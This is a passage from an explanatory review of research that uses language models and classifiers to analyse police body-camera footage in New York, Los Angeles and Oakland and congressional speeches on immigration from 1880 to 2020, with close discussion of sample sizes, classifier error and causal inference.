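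Transcription errors have the opposite effect, since the software missed "consent" in two of the six human-corrected transcripts that contained it. Allowing generously for such errors, the researchers estimate that at least 75% of the stops did not include the word "consent" and at least 40% did not include "search".

Instead, officers asked whether they could "check" something (36.7% of stops) or whether the person would "mind" (16.8%). "Check" makes a search sound minor. "Do you mind if I search you?" is worse, because someone who answers "no" may be agreeing (no, I don't mind) or refusing (no, you can't). The transcripts contain refusals in both forms. In 2.7% of stops someone, nearly always a civilian, said "no consent", "don't consent" or "not consent", and officers recorded consent as given in 51% of these stops. Some of those people may have changed their minds later, but it would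 be worth having a person watch the videos.

The racial differences here are weak. Only 102 of the stops involved white or other civilians, and a comparison of three groups (Black, Hispanic, and white or other) found no significant differences in wording. When the team compared Black civilians with everyone else, "mind" requests were 5.4 points more common in stops of Black civilians, but the word "search" was also 5.1 points more common. Perhaps these encounters were longer and so contained more of both. Either way, it is hard to conclude that officers were consistently less clear with Black civilians.

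### Choosing which recordings to audit

The model could also help auditors decide what to watch. The monitor's team had chosen its 1,156 Level 2 recordings at random and found that 216 of them, or 18.7%, were unreported stops. The researchers ranked the same recordings by stop probability, scoring each with a model that had not trained on it. The top 300 contained about half of the 216, a hit rate of 36.3%. Random sampling would have found about 56, so ranking roughly doubles what auditors find for the same work. This is the most solid result in the study because it compares the model with human judgments within one collection. The remaining unreported stops are harder to find, probably because some detentions are hardly audible, as when several officers silently surround a person.

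The projections to the whole department are much less reliable. According to the report, nearly all of the top 3% of recordings would be unreported stops, or about 5,490 of the 183,000 low-level recordings made each month. But this projection rests on seven correct recordings at the top of the list. Seven is 3% of the 216 unreported stops but 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings, and the researchers seem to have confused the two percentages. Using 0.6% would give about 1,100 a month, still based on seven cases. In an article for Vital City (2026), Voigt and Eberhardt write more cautiously of the top 1%, though they still expect "thousands" of undocumented stops a month.

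Unreported stops are also much rarer among all low-level encounters (about 3%, by the judges' count) than in the monitor's sample (18.7%), so a larger share of flagged recordings would be false alarms. In the simulation, the top 300 included about half of the unreported stops and about a fifth of the other recordings. With the same error rates and a base rate of 3%, only about 7% of flagged recordings would be unreported stops. Auditors could do better by watching only the recordings with the highest scores, but how much better is unknown until someone tries it on unaudited footage.

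Auditors also cannot use ranking to estimate how common problems are, because it is designed to select likely ones. The model tends to give higher scores to low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic civilians, so counting by race the stops found this way could exaggerate these groups' share. The Stanford team recommends keeping random samples to track trends and using the ranking to find individual cases.

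In her cover letter, Denerstein writes that the models "could be helpful" for screening footage before human review. The department and the researchers could not agree on data security, so professional transcribers had to correct transcripts inside Axon's own software. Many gave up, and they finished only 341 transcripts. *Monitor’s Thirtieth Report* (Denerstein, 2026), published in June 2026, gives the results of the monitor's own random audit of 325 videos from the third quarter of 2025. Her team found 35 stops, 10 of them unreported. That is 29%, down from 47% a year earlier, but with so few stops the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 45%. Auditors spend most of their time on videos that contain no stop, and ranking the videos would reduce that time.

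### Human ratings in Los Angeles

*Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), by a University of Southern California (USC) team, describes how people rated videos of 1,000 Los Angeles traffic stops. The team randomly chose 500 stops with a search and 500 without. The 42 annotators, who included former officers and people with a history of arrest, spent 13,000 hours on the videos. One annotator recorded the driver's apparent race, age and wealth, and others then rated how respectfully the officer and the driver behaved, from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful). The team presented descriptive results to the city's police commissioners in December 2025, while it was still training its AI model.

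Officers and drivers were both less respectful in stops with searches and insulted each other more often. According to the slides, officers insulted drivers in 20 of 438 stops with searches and 6 of 457 without. Drivers insulted officers in 40 of 436 stops with searches and 12 of 454 without. The USC team reports that officers' insults did not vary by the driver's race, but officers insulted drivers in only 26 stops, so the team could have detected only a large difference.

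LAist's *A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops* reports that in stops without searches, officers treated Black drivers with more respect than Hispanic drivers, and drivers who looked wealthier with more respect than those who looked poorer. The researchers found no significant difference between white and non-white drivers, and none by race or wealth in stops with searches. LAist does not report how large the differences were.

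The group sizes explain some of the null results.

| Perceived group | Stops without a search | Stops with a search |
|---|---|---|
| White | 66 | 17 |
| Black | 86 | 174 |
| Hispanic | 218 | 216 |
| Low income | 20 | 49 |
| Working class | 211 | 274 |
| Middle class | 118 | 76 |
| Wealthy | 15 | 9 |

Suppose ratings typically differ from the average by about 0.8 points, which is a guess. The average ratings for white and non-white drivers would then have to differ by about 0.2 points to be significantly different in unsearched stops, and by about 0.4 in searched ones. The Oakland students' respect ratings differed by 0.23 on a slightly shorter scale. In Los Angeles, a gap of that size would have a roughly even chance of being significant in the unsearched stops and about a one-in-five chance in the searched ones. With 17 white drivers, the lack of a significant difference is almost no evidence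 that the ratings were equal. The wealth result must come mainly from working-class and middle-class drivers, because there are so few drivers at either end. It may also be partly circular if annotators guessed a driver's wealth from how the officer behaved.

The table also shows a larger racial difference in searches than in any of the respect ratings. There are about two searched stops for every unsearched one among Black drivers, and about one for every four among white drivers. These are not search rates, because the USC team fixed the overall number of searches, but sampling this way changes the odds by the same factor for every group, so the ratio between groups is still meaningful. The odds of a search were about eight times as high for a stopped Black driver as for a stopped white one, before allowing for the reason for the stop or anything else. Since officers are less respectful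 when they search, Black drivers could receive less respect on average even if officers treated drivers of every race alike within each type of stop. Comparing drivers by race separately within searched and unsearched stops misses this, the same problem Zhang raised about controlling for the outcome in Oakland.

Captain Shannon White of the Los Angeles police told the commissioners that the department wanted to use the research for "actionable change". The department did not respond when LAist asked about the findings and whether it would use the AI tool.

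### Agreement and conflict with Oakland

In both New York and Oakland, the language in encounters with Black civilians differed from that in encounters with white civilians in a direction most people would find less welcome, and the difference remained after controls. But the two studies measured different things, so New York's stop probability does not replicate Oakland's finding on respect. An officer can detain someone politely or be rude in a casual Level 1 conversation. The stop probability also takes civilians' words into account, while the Oakland score leaves them out.

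The Los Angeles results conflict with Oakland's. In Los Angeles, the researchers rated respect itself and found no significant gap between white and non-white drivers. Searches do not explain the difference, because Oakland's gap also appeared in stops without a search or arrest. Sample size may explain much of it. Oakland had 299 white drivers and tens of thousands of scored utterances, while Los Angeles had 83 white drivers and rated each stop as a whole. A few extra uses of "sir" or "drive safe" can shift an average over thousands of utterances without moving a stop's rating from 4 to 5.

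The studies also compared different groups of drivers. The Los Angeles study pooled Black and Hispanic drivers as non-white, although officers treated the two groups differently. The Oakland study made no comparison with Hispanic drivers, so the clearest racial difference in Los Angeles neither supports nor contradicts the Oakland findings.

Unlike the Oakland students, the Los Angeles annotators also saw the driver and heard the officer's tone, which could soften a curt sentence or make a polite one sound contemptuous. They may also have judged the same behavior differently depending on who was in the car. Running the Oakland formula on transcripts of the Los Angeles stops would help to separate these explanations. If it showed a gap between Black and white drivers where the annotators found none, the studies' different ways of measuring respect would be the likely cause. If it also showed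 no gap, the small number of white drivers or a real difference between the cities would be a more likely explanation.

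## Listening experiments and the effect of police training

Transcripts leave out an officer's tone of voice, and scores computed from them do not show whether listeners would notice a difference or care about it. Several of the Oakland researchers have therefore played recordings of real stops to people who did not know the driver's race. By choosing who hears which recordings, the researchers can also test whether the recordings change what people think of the police.

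### Tone of voice without the words

*The Thin Blue Waveform* (2021), by Nicholas Camp, Rob Voigt, Dan Jurafsky and Jennifer Eberhardt, studied tone alone. The team took clips, each about 12 seconds long, of officers talking to Black and white men during traffic stops, and cut out the driver's speech. They filtered the officer's speech to mask the words but keep the tone, as Camp explains in an article for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Such filters usually remove the high frequencies that distinguish consonants and leave the pitch, loudness and rhythm, so the speech sounds like someone talking behind a wall.

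Listeners rated how warm, friendly, respectful and tense the officer sounded. According to Vice's *Cops Talk Less Respectfully to Black People Than White at Traffic Stops*, one scale ran from 1 ("very cold") to 6 ("very warm"), and officers averaged 3.50 with Black drivers and 3.72 with white drivers. The midpoint is 3.5, so officers sounded neutral with Black drivers and slightly warm with white drivers. Jurafsky similarly described the Oakland transcripts as showing extra respect for white drivers. The gap covers about 4% of the scale, compared with about 8% for the gap in the Oakland students' respect ratings. Camp told Vice that people should judge the size of the gap against how little information listeners had about each encounter.

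The researchers began with 100 clips for each group of drivers and repeated the study with 200 new ones. New clips are a better test than new listeners, because a few odd recordings could produce the same gap every time if the clips were reused. Two University of Michigan summaries give different totals. *Racial disparities in police officers’ tone of voice can undermine trust* (2021) reports 450 recordings of more than 100 officers, while *Black drivers get less respect from cops* reports 250 clips and 414 listeners.

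Camp grants that listeners might still guess an officer's race or gender from the filtered voice. This could create a false gap if listeners dislike certain voices and officers with those voices stop more Black drivers, but the researchers found that the officer's race and gender did not explain the result. Charles Ramsey, a former police chief of Washington, DC, says in a report carried by KVIA that tone also depends on the kind of stop, since officers speak differently to a suspected drunk driver than to someone stopped for a minor violation. The researchers say that other aspects of the stop did not explain the gap either.

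The gap in tone may have causes other than contempt. In his dissertation, Voigt modelled the listeners' ratings from simple features of the voice and found that listeners preferred officers who spoke at a lower pitch, more quietly and more slowly. He interprets this as a response to how anxious the officer sounded. Officers who are more nervous around Black men would produce this gap without meaning any disrespect. Officers who stop Black drivers on noisier roads might also produce it, because people raise their voices over traffic.

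### Does the tone affect trust?

To find out whether tone matters to the public, the team asked nearly 250 customers at a Department of Motor Vehicles office to listen to 20 clips each. Half heard only officers talking to Black men, and half only officers talking to white men. All the clips came from one police department, and the customers did not know how the two sets differed. They then rated the department on questions such as whether it cared about the community and deserved trust. Those who had heard officers talking to Black men gave it lower ratings.

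If the researchers split the customers at random, they differed only in which clips they heard, so the clips must have caused the difference in trust. A survey could not have shown this, because people who already distrust the police tend to hear the same voice more negatively. A correlation between trust and perceived tone would therefore not show which caused the other. The size of the effect in ordinary life is much less certain, because few drivers hear 20 officers in one sitting and the customers gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

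Later work by Camp suggests that the effect also depends on who is listening. The University of Michigan's *Using Police Body Camera Footage to Experimentally Assess the Effects* describes how he first had 266 online raters listen to officers in the opening 90 seconds of 160 stops. The raters found officers more respectful to white drivers and expected to feel less anxious in those drivers' place. He then played clips to Black and white community members while measuring their stress through heart activity and skin sweat response. In preliminary results, both groups judged the individual clips similarly, but Black listeners were more likely to generalize from a clip to the police department, Camp says in the University of Michigan's *Police body cams can measure effects of officer communication training*.

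### The first 45 words of a stop

Rho, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct*, asked whether an officer's opening words differ in stops that escalate, meaning those that end in a search, handcuffing or arrest. They took a month of vehicle stops of Black drivers in a medium-sized US city. They removed two stops in which police used force and nine in which the officer's opening contained words such as "arrest", which would have revealed the outcome. That left 577 stops, 81 of them escalated. Officers made 76 searches in these stops, and 62 turned up nothing incriminating.

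Two annotators read the first 45 words that the officer spoke to the driver, which took about 27 seconds on average. They counted six kinds of act: greeting the driver, giving the reason for the stop, asking for documents, asking for personal details, giving orders and questioning the driver's legitimacy ("Whose car is this?"). The researchers then used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The model has the form

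log(odds of escalation) = b₀ + b₁ × orders + b₂ × reasons + …

with further terms for the other four acts, the driver's and officer's gender, the officer's race and local crime rates. Raising the number e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the count rises by one.

Each order multiplied the odds of escalation by 1.29 (interval 1.08 to 1.55), and each statement of the reason multiplied them by 0.48 (0.26 to 0.90). None of the other four acts made a significant difference. For a stop with the average escalation rate of 14%, three additional orders would raise the probability to about 26%. The driver's gender mattered more than anything the officer said, and the odds were 4.66 times as high for men as for women.

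Officers opened 22% of the escalated stops with an order, against 8% of the others. They gave no reason for the stop in their first 45 words in 38% of the escalated stops, against 15% of the others. Because most stops do not escalate, these percentages imply that about seven in ten stops that opened with an order ended without a search, handcuffing or arrest. A neural network trained on the officers' words alone classified stops with 70.83% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of escalated and other stops. The opening words therefore help predict escalation, but they are far from enough to predict the outcome of a particular stop.

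The opening may not cause the escalation, since an officer who has already decided to search a car may begin with orders. Rho and colleagues answer that officers recorded 94% of the stops as traffic violations and that the result holds after controlling for the recorded legal grounds, but they acknowledge that officers sometimes use a traffic violation as a pretext to investigate someone. They also found no driver in the escalated stops who refused an order or refused to answer a question during the opening. Officers were therefore probably not responding to defiant words, but a transcript would not show a driver reaching under the seat. The study shows that the opening predicts the outcome, but not whether a different opening would have changed it.

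The study cannot show a racial difference in officers' language because every driver in it was Black. The researchers chose this sample because 15.3% of the Black drivers stopped that month were searched, handcuffed or arrested, compared with less than 1% of the white drivers. Black drivers made up 97.8% of all drivers with one of these outcomes, which leaves only about two others. That is far too few to show how officers begin escalated stops of drivers who aren't Black, and officers may give those drivers just as many orders.

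### What Black men heard in the openings

The team then tested whether listeners can hear the difference between escalated and ordinary stops. They recruited a nationally representative sample of Black men, 188 of whom met the criteria, and chose 50 stops of each kind. Each man heard the officer's first 45 words in five escalated and five ordinary stops, with the driver's speech masked, and imagined himself as the driver. About a quarter of the men had experienced police use of force.

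The researchers had registered four predictions in advance, and all four held. On average, in escalated stops, the men expected to feel worse, judged the officer more harshly, were more confident that the stop would end in handcuffing, a search or an arrest, and worried more about force. The standardized differences ranged from 0.24 to 0.31, which researchers usually call small, so responses to the two kinds of stop overlapped a great deal.

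Differences between the kinds of opening were much larger:

| Officer's first 45 words | Times heard | Men who expected a search, handcuffing or arrest | Men who were worried about force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, no reason | 125 | 84.8% | 80.8% |
| Orders and a reason | 241 | 62.2% | 65.9% |
| No orders, no reason | 245 | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| A reason, no orders | 1,269 | 36.6% | 47.4% |

These comparisons are exploratory. Each clip had about 19 listeners, so the 125 hearings in the top row come from only about seven clips, and one or two harsh officers could account for much of the 84.8%. The men also heard the officer's natural voice, so an officer who gives orders in a hostile tone would lower the ratings through both words and tone. Rho and colleagues say that the words drive the men's perceptions, but separating the effects of words and tone would require recordings of the same words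 in different voices.

The bottom row shows that even when the officer gave a reason and no orders, the men worried about force nearly half the time, although none of the stops involved any. Better openings might reduce this worry, but the table suggests they would not remove it.

The article also applies its categories to the first 27 seconds of George Floyd's encounter with Minneapolis police in 2020. The officer spoke nine times and gave only orders, while Floyd apologized, pleaded and twice asked what he had done. The researchers chose this case because of how it ended, so it illustrates the pattern but does not add evidence for it.

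### Training officers to speak differently

Giving the reason for a stop is one of the main recommendations of procedural justice, the idea that people trust and obey authorities more when they are treated fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler developed this idea in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Police courses usually divide it into letting people give their side, being neutral, treating them with respect, and showing trustworthy motives.

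After the 2017 study of respect, Oakland's police department added a module on traffic stops to a four-hour refresher course, which most staff took between March and July 2018. Officers discussed the study's results, watched more and less respectful versions of a stop, and learned five behaviors: greeting the driver and introducing themselves, stating the reason for the stop early, reassuring the driver, expressing concern for the driver's safety, and using formal titles such as "sir" rather than informal ones. The researchers helped write the module and evaluated it.

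Camp and colleagues compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's training date with 302 from the four weeks after it. The 122 officers did not know that anyone would analyze their recordings, so they had no reason to change their behavior, as they might with an observer in the car. The researchers counted how many of the five behaviors occurred in each stop instead of using the respect score. A program detected three of the behaviors, and people identified the other two by reading the opening of each stop, without knowing whether it came before or after the training.

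The average rose from about three behaviors per stop to 3.4. The odds ratios below compare stops after the training with stops before it.

| Behavior | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for safety | 1.81 | 1.13 to 2.90 |
| Reason for the stop | 1.60 | 0.98 to 2.60 |
| Reassurance | 1.47 | 1.02 to 2.13 |
| Greeting | 1.16 | 0.73 to 1.84 |
| Formal titles only | 1.06 | 0.69 to 1.64 |
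| All five in one stop | 2.25 | 1.14 to 4.44 |

An odds ratio of 1.81 would raise a 50% chance of hearing a remark about safety to 64%. Officers had little room to improve on greetings, which they already gave in over 80% of stops. The evidence is weaker for the individual behaviors than for the total, whose increase has a p-value of 0.007. With five tests, a cautious analyst would require a p-value below 0.01 for each, and the smallest, for safety, is 0.013.

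The researchers also measured whether officers asked drivers if they had any questions, which the module had not taught. The odds of this rose by a factor of 1.65. The article's statement that officers were "over two and a half times as likely" to ask does not match that odds ratio. If the change is real, it suggests that officers learned more than a checklist.

### What the before-and-after comparison leaves open

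The department had assigned officers to training dates at random. If every officer had kept the assigned date, the comparison would have come close to a randomized experiment. But only 35.8% attended their assigned session, partly because the department cancelled and rescheduled some sessions. Officers who attended late may differ from those who attended on time, for example because they were busier.

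Officers trained in different weeks over several months, so a single event in the city, such as a protest, could not easily make scores rise after each officer's training. If trained officers passed the advice on to colleagues who had not yet been trained, the comparison would understate the effect.

A bigger problem is that 68 of the 122 officers appear in the data only before or only after the training, so the improvement could reflect a change in who was making stops. When the researchers compared officers only with themselves, the estimate was still positive, at 0.14, but its interval ran from −0.03 to 0.31. There were too few officers with stops in both periods to settle the question. The study also ends after four weeks. The improvement did not fade in that time, but the effects of training on implicit bias often fade quickly.

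The training was a response to a racial gap, but the evidence doesn't establish whether it narrowed that gap. Camp and colleagues tested whether officers improved more with white drivers than with Black drivers and found a difference of 0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.37. The overall improvement on the same measure was 0.27, so the data are consistent with the training having helped both groups equally or only one of them. Only 93 of the 615 stops involved white drivers. The evidence that Black drivers benefited is stronger, since the improvement among their 290 stops was significant by itself. But the gap stays the same if officers improve equally with everyone.

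Titles were the exception. The odds that officers used only formal titles went down with Black drivers (odds ratio 0.63) and up with white drivers (2.26). Neither change was significant, but the difference between them was. Some officers said after the course that they used informal titles to build rapport with Black drivers. The Oakland raters had judged such titles less respectful, but a driver who has just called the officer "bro" may not mind being called the same. Officers used more of the language that raters had found respectful, but no driver rated these stops, so the study doesn't show whether drivers felt more respected.

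A randomized trial in several US cities was a stronger test of training, and it raises the same doubt about the effect on the public. Researchers assigned 28 officers to either a week of procedural justice training or a comparison group, then observed them at work. The trained officers were more likely to let people speak, to show neutrality and to treat them with respect, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Can training make policing fairer and more effective*. But surveys of residents in the areas they patrolled found no overall change in views of procedural justice. Many of those residents may never have dealt with the trained officers.

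### Oakland's reforms and later field trials

*After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland's Police Reform Offers New Hope* (Eberhardt, 2026) gives a broader and more hopeful account of Oakland. It was published in September, as a federal judge prepared to decide whether to end court oversight. Eberhardt writes as a participant, since the civil rights lawyers suing the department had invited her in as an expert. She describes a "substantial transformation" and says that stops of Black civilians fell by 43% after new policies and trainings.

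The courtesy training probably had little to do with that fall. *How AI Can Change the Way Police Talk to People* (Savchuk, 2026), a Stanford business school profile of Eberhardt, links it to a new question on the form officers fill in after a stop, which asked whether intelligence had led to the stop. In the following year, officers made about 12,000 fewer stops, and crime continued to fall. An earlier year had over 28,000 stops. If the number was similar just before the change, total stops fell by roughly 43%, and the share involving Black people hardly changed. Even so, far fewer Black residents would have faced an unnecessary stop. The lawyers who had sued the department also praised its progress in 2021, but without a comparison city, it is hard to say how much of the fall the question caused.

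More recent trials replace classroom training with software that reviews officers' footage. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomized trials in large US police agencies. In a department under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), officers had fewer encounters that fell below professional standards. In an agency without outside oversight, officers had a greater number of highly professional encounters. Because these trials were randomized, they give stronger evidence of cause than the Oakland results, but each agency improved on a different measure, so neither result replicates the other. Another trial, described in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI improve the use of police body-worn cameras*, also examines whether praise for highly professional encounters changes how officers behave. If software both gives the feedback and measures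 the outcome, officers may learn the phrases it rewards, so it matters whether its ratings agree with those of human observers. *Artificial intelligence in police research* tests this agreement on footage from a randomized trial of de-escalation training.

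## 140 years of speeches about immigration in the US Congress

Card and colleagues analyzed speeches from both houses of Congress in the Congressional Record from 1880 to 2020, along with about 5,000 presidential communications. These sources let them trace attitudes toward immigration further back than polls would, since pollsters began asking Americans about it only in the 1960s, and asked only occasionally until recent years. The researchers measured whether each speech was for or against immigration, which aspects of immigration speakers stressed, and how closely sentences about immigrants resembled sentences about animals, cargo and similar things.

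### Finding and labelling the speeches

Only about 1% of the 17 million speeches concern immigration, so nearly all the speeches in a random sample would have been about other subjects. The team instead used keywords to find passages that might be relevant. Research assistants at Princeton labelled 7,626 of these and judged 3,643 to be about immigration. They labelled a passage "for" if it valued immigrants and favored fewer restrictions, and "against" if it devalued them and favored more restrictions. A speaker who praises immigrants but wants to admit fewer of them fits neither label well.

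Most passages had at least two annotators, who often disagreed. The team handled this with a statistical model rather than a majority vote. The model estimates each annotator's habits, such as a tendency to choose "against" where others choose "neutral", and gives each passage a probability for each label, for example 70% against and 30% neutral. The team then trained RoBERTa further, first to fill in missing words in congressional speeches and then to reproduce the annotators' labels. The finished classifiers labelled every passage in the archive, and the team combined the passage labels into one label per speech.

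The classifier that decides whether a passage concerns immigration is about 90% accurate. That figure is hard to apply to the full archive, because about half of the annotated passages were relevant, while 99% of the archive's speeches are about something else. If the classifier wrongly selected 0.5% of those other speeches, they would make up about 84,000 of the 200,000 speeches counted as being about immigration. The real number is probably much lower, since few speeches on farm prices or naval budgets resemble an immigration debate, but the 90% figure doesn't establish that. Stanford HAI's *How Have Attitudes Towards U.S. Immigration Changed?* (2022) gives a lower starting total of 8 million speeches, perhaps because it leaves out procedural ones.

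### The rise in tone and the split between the parties

The average tone of the speeches was negative from 1880 until the Second World War. It did not become more negative before Congress introduced immigration quotas in 1921, so a sudden change of mood probably did not cause the quotas. Congress had been hostile for four decades, and presidents had blocked its earlier attempts at restriction. The political scientist Eric Gonzalez Juenke (2025) adds in *Why elected leaders began to speak more positively about immigration* that the tone did not shift around the stricter law of 1924 either.

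The tone became steadily more positive from 1940 until the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency in 1969. Since the early 1950s it has been positive on average in nearly every Congress. Card and colleagues think horror at the Nazi genocide was part of the reason, because speakers used more words that present immigrants as victims and fewer words about threats and deficiencies. Gonzalez Juenke stresses the Cold War, when a quota system that ranked people by origin embarrassed the United States among its allies and taking in refugees embarrassed communist governments. A speech welcoming refugees from communism would fit either account, so the scores can't show which is right. But the rise began several years before the Cold War, so the Cold War can explain only why it continued.

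The two parties sounded similar on immigration until the late 1970s, and the gap between them has grown fairly steadily since. Republicans in Congress were neutral or positive on average until the early 1990s. Both parties then became more negative for a time, around when the Cold War ended and Congress approved a free trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Democrats have since become more positive than ever, while Republican speeches are now about as negative as the average speech of the 1920s. A different measure, based on how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from the words used, shows the parties splitting on immigration after 2000.

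The team also ran the classifiers on presidential communications. Most modern presidents have been more favorable to immigration than the average member of Congress. Donald Trump was the first modern president to be more negative about it than the average member of his own party. The researchers advise more caution with these results because there is less presidential text. The classifiers were also trained on speeches in Congress, so they may be less accurate for presidents who speak very differently.

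### How a classifier that is often wrong can find a trend

Simple algebra shows how the tone classifier can find a trend despite its 65% accuracy, since most of its errors are between neutral and one of the two sides. Suppose the classifier labels 35% of the speeches for immigration as neutral, and 35% of those against it as neutral. Suppose it also mislabels 35% of the neutral speeches, half of them as "for" and half as "against". If P, N and A are the true percentages of speeches for, neutral and against, then

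measured "for" = 0.65P + 0.175N

measured "against" = 0.65A + 0.175N

measured tone = 0.65 × (P − A)

The neutral speeches cancel out, and the measured tone is 65% of the true tone. If the true tone rose from −40 to +20, the measured tone would rise from −26 to +13, but it would begin to rise at the same time and cross zero in the same year. The measured gap between the parties would also be 65% of the true gap, so on these assumptions the true gap is larger than the published one.

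Each two-year Congress has an average of about 2,800 immigration speeches, enough that chance would rarely move the tone by more than 3 points.

The calculation fails if the classifier makes more errors in one direction than the other. Suppose it labels 25% of neutral speeches as "against" and only 10% as "for". If 40 speeches in 100 are neutral, the measured tone is 6 points too low. A constant error lowers the whole line without changing its shape. But the trend is wrong if the imbalance or the share of neutral speeches changes over time, and a comparison between parties or nationalities is wrong if the imbalance differs between them. Collecting more speeches doesn't help, and the error bands in the published charts don't show this imbalance because they reflect only the number of speeches.

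Card and colleagues checked their results in several ways. Their annotators agreed about as well on old speeches as on recent ones. Classifiers trained separately on the earlier and the later speeches gave similar results for the years in between. The annotators' own labels, without any classifier, also show much the same pattern over time. This last check is the most convincing, but it can't detect small errors. If the 3,643 relevant passages were spread evenly, there would be about 260 per decade, and the tone of 260 passages is uncertain by about 10 points either way. That is enough to confirm a long rise from clearly negative to clearly positive, but not to rule out a lean of 5 points or to check each party or nationality decade by decade.

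Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, show that this is a practical problem even for much stronger models. They had large language models label German speeches by the kind of solidarity they expressed toward migrants. The best models matched human labels about as well as people matched one another, yet their mistakes distorted the trends. The models' labels overstated solidarity based on shared group membership, whereas the human labels showed mostly compassion for vulnerable people. The researchers largely recovered the human pattern by using a set of human labels to estimate and adjust for the models' errors. This correction, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), depends on the human labels being accurate. Accurate labels would be hard to get for tone in Congress, where annotators'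 agreement was only 0.48.

### Hedged speeches and other ways of labelling

All the checks on the classifier would miss a mistake that it shares with the annotators. Both might, for example, misread speakers who argue for restrictions in sympathetic language. In a 1968 debate in the British House of Commons, a speaker called for "a fair deal" for immigrants already in the country, then argued that the number of their dependants must be limited. In *Framing Migration* (Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues, 2025), a language model first labelled this statement as mixed. When asked for the overall intent of the mixed statements, it labelled most of them as opposed to migrants. If politicians learned after the war to express restrictive views more politely, some of the rise in tone could reflect a change in wording rather than in views. That can hardly explain the whole rise, because Congress also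 abolished the quotas based on national origin in 1965.

Ghafouri and colleagues relabelled Card's speeches with a newer model and added speeches up to July 2025. Using the same formula for tone, they likewise found that the American parties have drifted apart. The tones of Labour and the Conservatives tend to move together from year to year, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with −0.11 for Democrats and Republicans. They also found that hedging is less common in Congress than in the British Parliament.

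Two co-authors also labelled 100 statements by hand. Their agreement, measured by kappa, a statistic much like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.42 when they could choose among "for", "against", "mixed" and "neither", and 0.69 for telling "for" from "against" alone. Much of the disagreement, though not all, was therefore about the middle categories, as it was for Card's classifier. One co-author also agreed only moderately with the models on "for" and "against", with a kappa below 0.6.

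The finding that Congress has been positive about immigration since the 1950s depends on what one measures. Card and colleagues measure the speaker's position, which has been positive on average over that time. The website *Not Like Us* measures the feeling a paragraph expresses toward a group. It uses another language model to label each paragraph on immigration in the Congressional Record from 1873 to 2025, and most mentions across that period are negative. The two measures can differ because someone who describes how badly refugees are treated may be arguing to admit more of them. According to the website, its model also often labels speakers who criticize a stereotype as if they were endorsing it. Both measures show a split between the parties, with Republicans becoming much more negative than Democrats.

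Votes are a better outside check on Card's scores than another set of labels. *Descended from Immigrants and Revolutionists* (Feigenbaum, Palmer and Schneer, 2024) used the census to trace the families of members of Congress between 1889 and 1971. Members with immigrant parents or grandparents voted for more open immigration laws and, by Card's scores, spoke less negatively about immigration. The same was true in a comparison of districts where a candidate from an immigrant family had narrowly won with districts where one had narrowly lost. The difference in speech came mostly from making fewer negative speeches rather than more positive ones. This is good evidence that the scores reflect what members wanted, at least when comparing members of the same period, but it doesn't test the rise over time.

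### Speeches that mention Mexico, China and Italy

Card and colleagues compared nationalities by averaging the tone of all immigration speeches that mention a given country or its people. Members mentioned Mexico, China and Italy most often. Chinese immigrants came up in more than 20% of immigration speeches between 1880 and 1900, although they were less than 1% of the foreign-born population in 1900. Speeches mentioning them were overwhelmingly negative, and those mentioning Italians were slightly less so. The tone improved for all three groups between 1940 and 1970. But since the late 1970s, speeches mentioning Mexican immigrants have been more negative than those mentioning Italian immigrants, and the gap is about as large as the current one between Republicans and Democrats.

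Party doesn't explain this gap, because Democrats and Republicans mention Mexico about equally often when they discuss immigration. The subject of the speeches may explain more of it. To find out which words are associated with each label, the team fitted a simpler formula that reproduces the classifier's labels from single words. The table gives some of the most influential words.

| Period | Words that point to "against" | Words that point to "for" |
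|---|---|---|
| 1880–1934 | Chinese, undesirable, exclusion, cheap, laborers | industrious, property, agriculture, served, rights |
| 1935–1972 | aliens, illegal, criminals, subversive, deport | humanitarian, families, opportunity, contributions, children |
| 1973–2020 | illegally, control, terrorism, smuggling, dangerous | community, heritage, proud, Irish, Italian |

"Italian" now appears alongside "heritage" and "proud", so many speeches that use the word probably celebrate the descendants of people who arrived a century ago. Many speeches that mention Mexican immigrants are presumably about the border or a current bill. The gap would then partly reflect a difference in how Congress speaks about past and present immigration. This explanation is weaker for the years around 1900, when both Chinese and Italian immigration were current issues.

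The table also suggests that the classifier's errors could depend on nationality. In the early period, "Chinese" is one of the words that point to "against". Most speeches mentioning Chinese immigrants were hostile, so this is largely a real association, but the classifier could also label a neutral speech as hostile because it mentions them. Google's Perspective, a program that detects toxic comments, has a similar problem. It is 92% accurate, but TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found that it wrongly flags comments more often when the writers mention their race or ethnicity. When they used its labels in a statistical analysis, they got a relationship that did not appear with human labels. Card's classifier takes whole passages into account, so one word may have little effect, but measuring that effect would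 take many more human labels for each nationality.

The gap between parties has the same weakness. Card and colleagues note that "Hispanic" and "Latino" predict the label "for" partly because Democrats use them more. A neutral speech by a Democrat could therefore be labeled "for" because of its vocabulary, which would exaggerate the gap. The code released with the article includes a version that appears to correct for errors separately for each party.

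### Counting words that frame the issue

To capture what speakers were worried or pleased about, which tone doesn't show, the team drew up 14 lists of words, each representing a frame such as "crime", "family" or "labor". They began with words that speakers apply to immigrants significantly more often than to people in general. Several authors then independently sorted the words into frames and settled differences by majority vote. The measure is how often one group of speakers uses the words on a list, divided by how often another group does. If Republicans used crime words 12 times per 1,000 words and Democrats 8 times, the ratio would be 1.5. The published charts show the logarithm of the ratio, which is zero when the two groups use a frame equally often.

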